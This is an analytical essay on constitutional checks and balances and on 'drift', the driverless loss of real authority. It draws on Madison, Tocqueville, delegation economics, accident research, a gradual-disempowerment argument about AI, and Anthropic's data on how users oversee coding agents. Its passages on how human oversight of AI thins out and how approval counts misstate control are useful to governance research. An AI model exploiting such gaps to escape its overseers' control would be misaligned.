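# Checks and balances against usurpers, and the loss of authority that nobody drives

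## How a check on power works, and what sets it off

Checks and balances divide public authority among several offices and give each some way of stopping the others. For example, a president can veto a bill, a second chamber can vote it down, or a court can decline to enforce it. The best-known argument for this design comes from *The Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote as Publius in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the proposed Constitution of the United States.

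The essayists had in mind someone who tries to take power that belongs to somebody else, and a rightful holder who notices, objects and has the tools to make the objection count. But people can also lose authority that nobody is trying to take. A town council might let its finance officer draft the budget because he is good at it, and find ten years later that no councillor could draft one. A benefits agency might adopt an AI system to recommend decisions on claims. The staff accept the recommendations because they are usually right, and after a while that is all the staff do. Nobody in either case has broken a rule, and it is hard to say who should have objected, or when.

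Would a check of the traditional kind respond to a loss like that? The answer depends on what sets the check off.

### Four ways authority can move

A check here means an arrangement that lets one office or group detect and stop another's misuse or expansion of power. Four terms describe the movements of authority a check might have to deal with.

*Usurpation* is the taking of authority by someone who means to hold it and has no right to it, like a general who dissolves parliament and stays. An *encroachment* is a step, sudden or slow, by which one office moves into the authority of another. It may belong to a larger plan, or the office taking the step may want that one thing and no more. *Delegation* is a knowing grant of decisions to someone else, which the grantor can withdraw. *Drift* is a cumulative loss of real authority through many small steps, none of them taken in order to bring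 about the total. (Real authority is effective control over what happens, as against formal authority, the recognised right to decide.)

Three questions separate them.

| | Did anyone intend the total transfer? | Did the holder knowingly agree to it? | Can the holder still take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usurpation | Yes | No | Only by defeating the usurper |
| Encroachment | Sometimes; someone intends at least the step | No | Usually, if the holder resists in time |
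| Delegation | Yes, within limits the grantor chose | Yes | Yes |
| Drift | No | Perhaps to each step, never to the total | On paper, yes; in practice it depends how far the loss has gone |

After the council in the example delegated the budget, its legal position never changed, and it could reclaim the budget by a simple vote at any time. But it gradually lost the ability to do anything with the budget if it did reclaim it.

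Knowing agreement is hard to establish even when there is a signature. In 1876, a U.S. President signed a law that allowed the President to remove certain postmasters only with the Senate's consent. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the restriction down in *Myers v. United States* (1926), and declined to treat a President's signature on a bill limiting his removal power as proof that he had accepted the limit. That seems right, since in ordinary life people sign a long document for the parts they want. A thousand routine acceptances of somebody's convenient advice are even weaker evidence of knowing agreement than one signature under an explicit clause.

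In 1788, the Virginia convention on the Constitution was already debating whether power could be taken back once it was given. Patrick Henry argued, by Madison's account, that nobody had ever voluntarily given up a power once it was transferred to him. Madison answered that seven state legislatures had just surrendered some of their most important powers. He added that under the new system the people would keep the powers and only delegate them, for short terms, to representatives who had to answer for their use. Much of what follows is about how power delegated on Madison's terms can become the permanently lost power Henry had in mind, while everybody still calls it delegated.

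### Madison's design, taken apart

Madison did not think that written limits would hold by themselves. In *The Federalist 48* he asked whether it would be enough to mark the boundaries of each department precisely and trust to "these parchment barriers against the encroaching spirit of power". In *The Federalist 51*, which appeared in a New York newspaper on 6 February 1788, he proposed arranging the inside of the government so that its parts would keep each other in place. Hamilton also claimed that essay, but the editors of the scholarly edition give it to Madison on internal evidence.

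A check on power has five parts: a trigger, detection, a motive to resist, the means to resist, and a remedy. Madison names the motive and the means. His wording implies the other three, and Hamilton's essay on the veto helps explain them.

The trigger for a check is an act by another department. Madison wants officeholders to resist "encroachments of the others", and his precautions are meant for a contest between parties with separate wills. Each department should have "a will of its own", its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and nobody's salary should depend on a rival.

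He says less about detection. He comes closest in a remark about lower offices, where the aim is that "the private interest of every individual, may be a centinel over the public rights". He seems to think that whoever stands to lose from an encroachment will notice it first, because the loss alerts them, so no separate watchman is necessary.

Madison says that officeholders need "personal motives to resist encroachments", and that the way to supply them is to tie each officeholder's own interest to the constitutional rights of the office. He thinks it safer to rely on officials' dislike of losing power than on their love of the constitution, although later critics have disputed whether officeholders feel that attachment to their offices at all. Hamilton adds in *The Federalist 73* (1788) that a legislature able to raise or cut a President's pay at will could starve or bribe him into submission,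 so the Constitution fixes his pay for the whole of his term.

Means are the legal powers that let someone block what they object to. Madison says the provision for defence must be "commensurate to the danger of attack". He reasons that the legislature is the strongest branch in a republic, so the designer should split it into two chambers that are elected differently and connected as little as possible. The executive is weaker, so it may need strengthening. But he was wary of giving the President an absolute veto, because the President might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones.

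The remedy is whatever follows if the resistance succeeds, such as a bill dying, a court voiding a seizure, or an officer keeping his job. Hamilton thought much of the remedy's effect would come without anybody invoking it, because people often give up an attempt when they expect an obstruction they cannot control.

Under the rule of proportion, a constitution writer decides how strong to make a defence by estimating an attacker's strength. This ties the whole design to an adversary, so someone who applies the rule to an office that nobody is attacking will conclude that it needs almost no defence. That is sensible if attack is the only way to lose power. Madison had some reason to write as if it were, because he thought the state constitutions he was criticising had left weak branches open to attack by strong ones.

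### One veto from start to finish

In 1920 Congress passed a bill to create a national budget system and an independent audit of the government's accounts, run by a new official called the comptroller general. The President would appoint him with the Senate's consent, but only Congress could remove him, by impeachment or by a concurrent resolution of both houses after notice and a hearing, as the House Select Committee on the Budget's *National Budget System* (1921) recounts. The removal clause triggered a veto from President Woodrow Wilson, who believed that the power to remove such an officer belonged to him.

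The President could detect this encroachment with almost no effort because it was written in a bill, and every bill goes to him before it can become law.

Wilson's motive is less obvious, because he wanted the budget system. He had advocated one for years, according to an encyclopedia entry on the *Budget and Accounting Act 42 Stat. 20 (1921)*. A newspaper report of the time, *Veto Falls on Budget Bill*, describes him returning the bill on 4 June with the "greatest regret" because he was "in entire sympathy with its objects". So he put off a policy he favoured in order to keep a power of his office, as Madison's theory predicts. But the case gives the theory only limited support, because Wilson had nine months left in office and little prospect of ever dismissing a comptroller general himself. He may have acted from constitutional conviction, which Hamilton also allowed for when he wrote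 that some men will do their duty at every hazard. Wilson was not the only president to use the veto this way. Richard Nixon later vetoed a bill that would have abolished the two top posts in his budget office and immediately re-created them, so that the men already serving would have needed the Senate's approval to stay. He called the bill a grave violation of the separation of powers.

Wilson used the veto, which Congress can override only with two thirds of each house. The House tried to override it that same day but fell ten votes short. The vote was 178 to 103, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes, and two thirds of the 281 votes cast would have been 188.

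There was also a remedy, at least for a while. *House Changes Bill to Suit President* describes how the House amended the bill the next day to give the President control over removal, then passed it again. The episode is a clear example of all five parts. The legislature claimed what the President regarded as an executive power, the President refused, and the legislature backed down within about a day.

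The Senate did not pass the amended bill. In 1921 the House committee restored the old removal clause, and Wilson's successor signed a nearly identical law, so Congress kept the removal power. The defence had depended on who was president, and the new president did not mount it. A partial judicial remedy came 65 years later, when the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress could not entrust executive powers to the comptroller general because it had retained the authority to remove him. The ruling took some newly assigned deficit-cutting duties away from him but left the removal clause in place.

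It was also unclear who was encroaching on whom. The committee pointed out that Congress had no control over its appropriations once it had made them, and that auditors who owed their jobs to the President could hardly expect to keep them if they criticised waste in his departments. To the committee, the clause looked like a way for Congress to protect its own power of the purse. Both branches thought they were defending themselves. Madison's mechanism needs somebody to feel an encroachment and resist it, but it can work tolerably well even while the parties disagree about who started it.

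The same bill also made a much larger change, and no check responded to it. Until then, each bureau had decided what to request, the Treasury had compiled the requests into a book of estimates, and the committees of Congress had reviewed them. The bill gave the President the job of drafting a single national budget, with a new bureau to help him. The committee welcomed this, arguing that the old estimates were a patchwork for which nobody took responsibility and that the new arrangement would "greatly reduce the drudgery of committees". Dearborn, in *The “Proper Organs” for Presidential Representation* (2018), describes the result as a formal licence for the President to set the agenda in budgeting, and notes that some scholars date the modern presidency from it.

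This was delegation by all three tests, since Congress intended it, agreed to it in full knowledge, and could repeal it. The committee anticipated the worry, and insisted that Congress would remain free to raise or cut any figure and that members would examine the President's budget as minutely as they had examined the old estimates. It may well have been a good reform, and nothing in the record of 1921 shows that Congress lost anything it wanted to keep. In terms of the five parts, however, the veto belonged to Wilson, whose branch stood to gain. Congress had the means to resist, since it could have declined to pass the clause, but it had no encroachment to resist. The assurance about undiminished scrutiny said only what members ought to do, and nothing in the bill would trigger a response if they gradually stopped doing it.

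American courts have at times treated consent of this kind as close to conclusive. In the Steel Seizure case of 1952, the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's takeover of the steel mills, which he had ordered on his own authority. Justice Jackson's concurrence proved the most influential opinion. According to Law & Liberty's *Enforcing the Separation of Powers*, the concurrence's main theme was that liberty was essentially protected whenever the legislature had authorised the executive's action. On that view, the check is set off only when the executive takes power that the legislature has not given it.

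A veto is also limited as a remedy, because it can only keep things as they are. Hamilton counted this as a merit, since he thought the great vice of American governments was too much law-making. But it means that a veto protects an office only against new losses of power. A President who discovers that his predecessors let some power lapse cannot use the veto to recover it.

### Slow and driverless are different properties

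The founders considered gradual seizures of power as well as sudden ones. Madison described his device in Federalist No. 51 as a security against "a gradual concentration" of powers in one department. Hamilton warned that without a veto the President might "gradually be stripped of his authorities by successive resolutions" or lose them all in a single vote. He thought the veto would protect against both.

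Madison went further in the speech he gave in Virginia on 6 June 1788. He said there that he believed the people had more often lost freedom by "gradual and silent encroachments of those in power" than by violent and sudden usurpations. This is about as clear a statement of the slow danger as anyone could ask for. (In the speech it is a concession. He went on at once to argue that in republics the commonest road to despotism had been majorities trampling on minorities, and the factions and commotions that this produced.)

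The encroachments in the quotation are slow and quiet, but they are still the work of particular people, "those in power." Likewise, the legislature passes each of Hamilton's successive resolutions, and each one reaches the President as a bill he can refuse. Spreading a usurpation over thirty years may make it harder to notice, but at every point someone is carrying it out, and a person who knew about the plan could say who.

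A transfer has a *driver* if some actor aims at the total and the process would stop without that actor. A driver can act quickly, as in a coup, or slowly, through a series of small encroachments. Drift is slow and has no driver. Some people may well gain from it without ever having wanted the total, which makes them beneficiaries rather than drivers. Madison's argument covers slow transfers that have a driver. Extending it to transfers without one would require showing that the trigger still works when no step is an encroachment. Madison gives no argument for this, probably because the case did not occur to him.

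Henry, Madison's opponent, also thought the danger to liberty would come from people whom a citizen might suspect, though the two men disagreed about nearly everything in the proposed Constitution. The day before Madison's speech, Henry had told the convention to guard the public liberty with jealous attention and to "suspect every one who approaches that jewel".

### Tocqueville's guardians

Half a century later, Alexis de Tocqueville described something closer to drift. He had returned to France from a visit to the United States worried that democratic societies might be prone to despotism. After five more years of thought, he wrote, he was just as worried, but about something different. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), part four, chapter six, he tried to define a kind of oppression for which he could find no name.

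Tocqueville imagines citizens who live apart from one another, roughly equal and absorbed in private comforts. "An immense and tutelary power" stands over them as a guardian. It provides for their security, smooths their pleasures, manages their main concerns and directs their industry. It would resemble a parent's authority if it aimed to prepare people for adulthood, but it keeps them in childhood. It rarely forces anyone to act, but it surrounds life with small, uniform, complicated rules, so that people use their own judgement less often and on fewer matters, and come to regard the arrangement as a benefit.

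Two of Tocqueville's claims matter most for a theory of checks. The first is that this servitude can coexist with "some of the outward forms of freedom", and can even establish itself under the sovereignty of the people. Citizens want both to be led and to remain free, so they elect their guardians and console themselves that they chose them. The second is that losing freedom in minor affairs is especially dangerous. Obedience on a few great occasions is easy to recognize and weighs on few people, but subjection in small matters affects everyone daily. It wears people down without driving them to resist, until they give up exercising their own will.

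Most of Madison's five parts do not operate here. The losers do not experience a loss, so the sentinel has nothing to report. Their private interest, which Madison counted on to make them resist, inclines them to accept. They keep the means to resist, above all the vote, but Tocqueville expected them to gradually lose the ability to use it well.

Yet even Tocqueville does not describe a loss of authority that nobody drives. His guardian is a government with preferences. It works willingly for the people's happiness, but "chooses to be the sole agent and the only arbiter" of it. Earlier in the chapter he says that most European rulers had already exploited democratic conditions to extend their power. Intention plays a smaller part here than in Madison, and the citizens' consent a much larger one, but someone is still gathering authority. On the three questions, Tocqueville's case lies somewhere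 between encroachment and drift.

It is also a conjecture. He says he is tracing the features under which despotism *may* appear, and he gives no example of a country where the process had run its course. Nor did he expect the result to last. He called a constitution that was republican at the top and monarchical everywhere else "a short-lived monster", which would end either in freer institutions or in submission to a single master. The chapter is therefore good evidence that someone had conceived of a mild and largely consensual loss of authority by 1840, but other evidence is needed to show whether and how such losses happen.

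The defences he recommends in the next chapter are again mostly adversarial. He wants a free press, through which an oppressed citizen can appeal to the nation, strong associations that can defend their rights against the government, and independent courts. He observes that courts never volunteer their help but wait for a complaint. He meant this partly as praise, since even the weakest complainant can force a court to listen. But it also leaves the courts idle in the situation he described in the previous chapter, where the people losing their independence are content and have no complaint to bring.

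### Devices that run on the calendar

The American Constitution also contains devices that work without an encroachment to set them off, and the most important is the election. The President's term ends after four years however he has behaved, and nobody has to detect an abuse or accuse anyone for the next election to be held.

In number 51, Madison called a dependence on the people "no doubt the primary controul on the government". He placed the rivalry between departments, for which the essay is famous, among the "auxiliary precautions" that experience had shown to be necessary as well. His answer to Henry in Virginia also relied on short terms and on representatives who must answer to the people. Doubts about whether checks respond to drift therefore apply to the auxiliary precautions, which an adversary has to set off. Those doubts do not automatically extend to elections, or to rules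 under which a power expires on a set date unless someone renews it.

But a date replaces only the trigger. Someone still has to notice what has changed since last time, care about it, and be able to act on it, and in an election that falls to the voters. Tocqueville had doubts about them. He wrote that the people shake off their dependence just long enough to choose a master, then sink back into it, and that this "rare and brief exercise of their free choice" does not stop them from losing the habit of thinking and acting for themselves. He says they keep trying new methods of election and are surprised each time that the trouble persists.

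## How authority moves when nobody is taking it

The town council in the opening example stopped examining its budget because the finance officer drafted it well. Economists have a model of how this happens that doesn't require anyone to want power. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) start with a boss who can always overrule her subordinate and ask how often she will. They mention shareholders who have little control over their board of directors, and presidents who actually control only a small share of the executive branch's decisions.

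### Why a good delegate gets less attention

Suppose an overseer and a delegate have to choose one project from a list, or none. The projects look alike at first, but at least one would be a disaster, so neither wants to choose without knowing more. Each can put effort into finding out what the projects would yield. The overseer succeeds with probability E by putting in effort g(E), which climbs more and more steeply as E rises. The delegate succeeds with probability e.

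The overseer gains B from the project that suits her best. The delegate may prefer a different one, and if his choice goes ahead, she gains αB on average. The number α (alpha), between 0 and 1, measures how far the two agree.

The overseer has the last word throughout. If she has found out the answer, she picks her own favourite, whatever the delegate proposes. If she has not, she approves his proposal, because αB is better than nothing and much better than a blind guess. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping, and they say that in such cases the delegate has real authority without formal authority. If neither of them knows anything, they do nothing. Her expected gain is therefore

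EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

She increases her effort until a little more of it would cost as much as it brings in, which happens when

(1 − αe)B = g′(E)

The left-hand side is the value to her of a little more attention, and the right-hand side is its cost. Knowing the answer herself would bring her B, but she could have expected αeB from the delegate anyway, so she gains only the difference, which shrinks as the delegate gets better.

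For example, let B = 1 and g(E) = E²/2. The condition then becomes E = 1 − αe. Let α = 0.9, and suppose this means that the two favour the same project nine times in ten, and that in the tenth case his favourite is worth nothing to her. The table compares a delegate who finds the answer half the time with one who nearly always does.

| | e = 0.5 | e = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's attention, E | 0.55 | 0.145 |
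| She decides for herself | 55% | 14.5% |
| She approves a proposal she has not examined | 22.5% | 81% |
| Neither knows enough to act | 22.5% | 4% |
| The outcome is the one she would have picked | 75% | 88% |
| She approves something she would have replaced if she had looked | 2% | 8% |

On these numbers, the overseer is right to pay less attention. She gets what she wants more often than before and with less effort, so her gain, net of effort, rises from 0.60 to 0.87. Her formal authority has not changed, but she now makes about one decision in seven.

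In this model the delegate proposes whatever suits him, but the benefit he gets from his favourite project does not appear in her equation. If he wanted exactly what she wants (α = 1), her attention would fall further, to 0.05. If they agreed only half the time, she would keep it at 0.525 even with the better delegate. The departments in Madison's design, each with a will of its own, resemble the pair who agree half the time. Madison's design assumes a level of distrust that a loyal and competent assistant gradually removes.

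Other ordinary features of working life also shift authority to delegates. An overseer with ten equally good delegates has to spread her attention, and with this cost function she examines each one's work a tenth as often as she would if she had only one. Aghion and Tirole find that a firm does best to overload its managers somewhat, because a manager with no time to interfere will not discourage initiative. If delay is harmful and the overseer trusts the delegate enough, she approves without checking at all.

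The delegate also responds to the overseer. He has less reason to look for answers if he expects her to overrule him, so he works harder as she looks less, which gives her reason to look even less. Aghion and Tirole assume that this process settles at a stable point. The delegate's response fits people better than software, which doesn't need to be motivated, but the fall in the overseer's attention does not depend on it.

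So far this is sensible delegation. The model covers a single decision, and the overseer knows both e and α. If the delegate got worse, she would go back to checking. A real overseer has to estimate α from experience, and her own records can mislead her. In the example, she and the delegate prefer the same option in 90% of cases throughout. She can overrule him only when she has looked, so she accepts 94.5% of his proposals when E is 0.55 and 98.5% when it is 0.145. Anybody reading the file would conclude that the two had come to agree more closely, when she was only checking less often.

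### How small transfers add up

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the overseer settles at a new level of attention and stays there. The loss of authority keeps growing only if somebody keeps making new transfers.

A hypothetical agency verifies an arms-control treaty. AI systems do most of the daily work. They choose which sites to visit, read the satellite images, and draft findings on whether each state is complying. A human board has the final say on everything. Each quarter, the board looks for kinds of decision where it has not changed a draft in a long time, and it hands 5% of the decisions it still makes to the AI systems.

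After n quarters the board keeps 0.95ⁿ of its original decisions. That comes to 81% after one year, 36% after five years and about 13% after ten. It has lost half of them by the middle of the fourth year.

The board gave up 87% of its decisions in forty small votes. Each proposal had a good record behind it, and the members compared each one with the position a quarter earlier. No meeting ever considered a proposal to give up the full 87%, and the members would probably have rejected one in the first year. The transfers also shrank, from 5% of everything the board decided in the first to about 0.7% of the original total in the fortieth. A rule that required special scrutiny for large transfers would therefore have its best chance of catching something at the start, when there is least to worry about.

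Having a board as the overseer may not help. Aghion and Tirole also consider several overseers who share the benefit of a good decision equally, while each puts in her own effort to check, so each has some reason to leave the checking to the others. With the same numbers as before and the better delegate, the chance that anyone on a five-member board has examined a given draft is about 12%, against 14.5% for a single overseer. This result depends on how much effort checking takes. If every member can do a little checking with almost no effort but none can do much, a bigger board checks more.

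The 5% and the assumption that the board never stops delegating are both invented. A real board might hand over routine decisions but refuse to hand over the ones it cares about. Aghion and Tirole's analysis gives some reason to expect this, since an overseer does best to delegate matters that are relatively unimportant to her or on which she can trust the delegate. A board that kept the most serious 13% of its decisions might have lost very little.

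But a count of decisions can also mislead in the other direction. If the AI systems choose the sites, the board will vote only on violations at those sites. And the forty votes amount to drift only because nobody chose the total. If the board had planned in the first year to end up with 13%, the same votes would have been a delegation.

### Evidence from accidents

The board example is only arithmetic. Research on industrial and military accidents has better evidence that organisations really do move in this way.

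Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, drew on decades of research into industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. He pictures people at work as moving within a space with three edges. Past one edge the firm goes broke, past another the workload becomes unbearable, and past the third the operation becomes unsafe. Rules never settle every detail of a job, so people try out variations, and Rasmussen compares their movements to the random jostling of molecules in a gas. But workers also learn which methods take less effort, and managers press for lower costs. Both pressures push the work away from the edges that people feel every day and towards the safety edge, which they may not be able to see.

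Authority can move this way without anyone being reckless. Rasmussen observes that workers practically never follow instructions to the letter, because whoever wrote them could not foresee every local circumstance. Civil servants can strike by following the rules exactly.

Rasmussen also points out a drawback of giving hazardous plants several layers of defence so that no single failure can cause an accident. If someone skips one safeguard, the others hold, so nobody gets a warning, and the people in charge of the remaining safeguards do not learn that more now depends on them. Where cost pressure dominates, he expects such defences to decay over time.

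Rasmussen's main illustration is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. A shipyard had added equipment to the vessel, truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and passenger managers took on too many passengers. Operations managers moved the ship to a different port, where the docking procedure had to change, and put the crew under time pressure. Each was trying to run one part of the business efficiently, and none of them could see the whole. He writes that the stage for an accident is "prepared through time by the normal efforts of many actors". He thinks that if an extra precaution had prevented the final slip, another slip would very likely have set off the accident later.

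Rasmussen cites court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl as well as Zeebrugge. These are good evidence that the migration can happen, but weaker evidence of how often it does, because all four cases were disasters. Firms that felt the same pressures but stayed well within safe limits would not be among them. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, a later simulation study, reproduced the migration using his assumptions. That shows his account is coherent, but not how often the migration happens.

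A military case is closer to the subject of authority because it involves people whose job was to control what others did. On 14 April 1994, two U.S. Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two U.S. Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The fighter pilots had mistaken the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hind helicopters. An American AWACS radar plane was in the air to provide warning and control for the operation's aircraft, including the helicopters. These facts come partly from GAO, the congressional audit office that the comptroller general runs.

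According to The National Interest's *Tragedy*, the order listing the day's flights gave no details about the helicopters, and the AWACS controller did not pass any on. The pilots, whose task was to clear the zone of hostile aircraft, did not know that friendly helicopters were already in it.

Snook (2002), in *Friendly Fire*, tried to explain how this could happen when almost two years of investigation, with practically unlimited resources, had found no culprit and no smoking gun. (The Air Force itself blamed a chain of errors that began with the general in command.) He attributed it to "practical drift", in which what people do slowly moves away from written procedures. A shortcut that seems to work becomes normal through repetition, and eventually the people who use it no longer think of it as a departure from the procedures.

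Snook's idea adds to Rasmussen's by explaining how the gap between the written and the actual procedure can be harmless for years, then do damage when somebody relies on the written one. Suppose the treaty agency's rules still require the board to review every finding of compliance. The board members know that they skim most of them, but a government that decides not to rearm because the board approved a finding may not know it.

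Neither Rasmussen nor Snook was writing about the loss of authority, and their cases differ from it in one important way. The drifts they described ended in wreckage, which set off inquiries and made it clear to everyone that something had gone wrong. A board may lose control of its decisions without any crash, and if the AI systems keep making good findings, there is no obvious point at which anyone would discover the loss.

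### When a state no longer needs its people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to whole societies. They argue that humanity could permanently lose influence over its future to AI, even if AI improves only in small steps and no AI system ever tries to seize power. They trace the process through the economy, culture and the state, the last of which bears most directly on constitutional checks.

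Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that citizens influence governments both explicitly, through elections and other channels for public input, and implicitly, because governments need their cooperation. In the researchers' view, the implicit influence may matter more. Governments have always needed taxpayers, soldiers, police and clerks, and they need most citizens to obey the law without being forced. Citing the historical work of Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need pushed states to become more inclusive and responsive. A state that wants an educated workforce and a motivated army has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff his security services, and those people can refuse an order.

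This implicit dependence is unusual because it needs no trigger, one of the five parts of a check. A government that ruins its taxpayers loses revenue whether or not anybody has detected an encroachment or objected to it. This dependence is perhaps the closest thing in ordinary politics to a defence that works by itself, and no constitution had to create it.

AI could weaken that dependence in several ways. If AI systems produced most of a country's output, government revenue would come from their profits rather than from people's wages. If they did most of the work of surveillance and fighting, fewer people would be in a position to disobey. If they drafted and interpreted the law, human discretion would have less influence on how it was applied.

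Governments would also have reasons to let this happen. They compete with other states that may adopt AI faster, and automated administration could be quicker, more consistent and eventually cheaper. AI systems that remain under control do not take bribes, build up independent power bases or challenge authority out of conviction. That would appeal most to a ruler who wants more control. Kulveit and colleagues say the process needs no deliberate scheme by AI systems, but it is unclear whether it would be free of human schemers.

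The milder outcome they describe might look like good government, with less crime and petty corruption and better public services. Elections continue, but the winners ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them, and even what the existing law is. In the extreme version, the state comes to treat human participation as a source of error and delay, and people struggle to keep basic freedoms.

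Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that the state, the economy and culture could keep one another in check, much as branches of government are supposed to. They answer that influence between these systems can work against people as easily as for them, as when tobacco companies used their money to shape both policy and public attitudes. They add that fixing a problem in one system can create a weakness in another. If governments tax AI companies and distribute the money to citizens who have lost their jobs, those citizens keep an income but come to depend on a state that no longer relies on them for revenue.

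The best real evidence for the argument is the rentier state, a country that lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people. Such governments can be less responsive to their citizens, as the argument predicts. The pattern has exceptions, however. Norway was an established democracy before it had any oil income, and it has remained one. That matters, because the dispute turns on whether explicit control can survive when implicit dependence is gone. If voters who are no longer needed can still remove a government, then the loss of dependence is worrying but not decisive. Kulveit and colleagues believe that explicit control would weaken too, for instance because AI decision-making could become too complex for oversight boards to review. They give reasons for this rather than evidence, as one would expect with something that has not happened yet. (A simulation by Sahoo (2026),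 in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, ends with voting rights intact and real power gone, but its assumptions do much of the work.)

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also warn against treating every transfer of decisions as a step towards the worst case. They argue that delegation alone is not disempowerment as long as people keep effective decision rights, options for replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. On that view, whether a state can still reverse the delegation matters more than how many decisions it hands over.

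### What people do with AI agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some figures on how people delegate to AI in everyday work, including with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as running code, as well as write text. By default, users have to approve each action before Claude Code takes it, but they can switch to automatic approval.

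Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run entirely on automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions. The Aghion–Tirole model would predict this, since people who have found the agent reliable spend less effort checking it beforehand.

Interruptions also rose with experience. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops. If experience had simply made people careless, the rate should have fallen. Anthropic concludes that users shift their oversight from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

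The Decoder, a technology news site, was less impressed, and noted that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Both descriptions are fair, since the rate nearly doubled but started low. Experienced users still let about nine in ten turns run without interruption.

It is also unclear how many of the interruptions were oversight. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason, at 32%, was that the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone. Anthropic adds that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway. People who disliked the tool had presumably stopped using it long before their 750th session, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start.

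Inside Anthropic the trend went the other way. Between August and December 2025, the tool's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. A model in which good delegates get less attention would predict that fall, but better work also needs fewer corrections, and we can't separate the two explanations by counting interventions.

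Anthropic also looked at individual actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. Humans appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex. Someone designing oversight from scratch would probably want the reverse. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. Its AI model Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower.

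Some of the pauses came from the agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic considers these stops an important kind of oversight, but acknowledges that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. The stops are clearly useful, but a user who relies on them lets the agent judge when the user has something to decide, which in Madison's terms means that the supervised party controls when it is checked.

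All of this comes from one company studying its own products over a few months in late 2025 and early 2026, and the evidence on experience comes from programmers, who can run the code to see whether it works. Anthropic cautions that the shift away from approvals may be slower, or take another form, in fields where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it. Judging whether a foreign laboratory is complying with a treaty seems to be one of those fields.

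### Why fewer approvals need not mean less control

Approvals are a poor measure of control, so a fall in approvals need not mean a fall in control. Aghion and Tirole's overseer approves every proposal she has not examined, so someone counting her signatures would think she was most active when she was deciding least. An editor who lets a trusted reporter work alone for a week approves nothing during that time, but gives up very little control, because the editor still reads the finished article and can refuse to print it.

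Anthropic makes the same point about its users, arguing that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters. It advises regulators not to require a human to approve every action, saying this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement of this sort, which they call contingent delegation. The delegate can start a project without asking, and the overseer may evaluate it afterwards and stop it. Stopping it reduces her payoff by c. If her preferred project is sometimes worth a little more than c to her and sometimes a little less, she will overrule the delegate only when she stands to lose more than c. She therefore intervenes less than an overseer who requires prior approval, but keeps more control than one who has permanently given up the decision.

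How much control she keeps depends heavily on c. For a programmer, c is usually small because earlier versions of the code still exist. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions that customers' agents took appeared to be irreversible. For the treaty board, c could be very large. Once the agency has cleared a site and governments have cut their forces because of that finding, the board cannot restore the earlier situation by reopening the file.

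Reversal can also become harder after the delegation, which raises c, even if nobody transfers any more authority. The agency may let its contract with a second group of analysts lapse because nobody was using them. Other bodies may build their own procedures around the AI systems' reports. The inspectors who once did the work by hand retire, and their successors may not have the skill. If c rises, the board will overrule the AI systems less often, even if their findings are no better than before and its members are just as attentive.

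## Whether a drift of authority ever lacks a driver

Nobody at the treaty agency set out to take authority away from the board, but several parties could gain from the board losing it. The company that supplies the AI systems earns more as they do more of the work. The director gets credit for lower costs. Some governments may prefer software whose behavior they have learned to predict over a suspicious board. If a board member proposed bringing back human review of every finding, the company, the director and those governments would all have a reason to argue against her.

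A sceptic could say that this was an encroachment all along. On this view, someone always gains when authority moves, and the people who gain help it move, which they can do without meeting or mentioning the total shift. An observer who finds no driver hasn't looked hard enough. If the sceptic is right, Madison's design may need better ways to detect encroachment but no new parts, because there will always be an opponent to resist.

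### Changing a policy by leaving it alone

The sceptic can find support in research on laws that stay the same while the world around them changes. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) gives the U.S. minimum wage as an example. It does not rise automatically with prices, so it loses value until Congress raises it. Someone who wants it lower only has to stop Congress from acting.

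Political scientists call this policy drift. It changes what a rule does, whereas a drift of authority changes who really decides. The two can happen together, as in a case that *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker, 2004) calls a textbook example. Before 1974, only the states could regulate private health insurance in the United States. That year Congress passed a law on workplace benefits, which included a clause exempting any health plan an employer financed directly from state rules. Hardly anyone noticed the clause at the time, but companies soon saw that by setting up such plans they could escape state rules and stop sharing medical risks with other firms. The states kept their formal authority over insurance, but it covered fewer workers with every firm that switched.

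Each employer could switch for its own reasons, so none had to want the states to lose authority. But when reformers later tried to extend coverage, employers and their allies wanted to keep the clause, and they only needed to stop Congress from revising it. Hacker says they managed this fairly easily, because they lobbied well, the issue was complicated, and American institutions make it hard to change any law.

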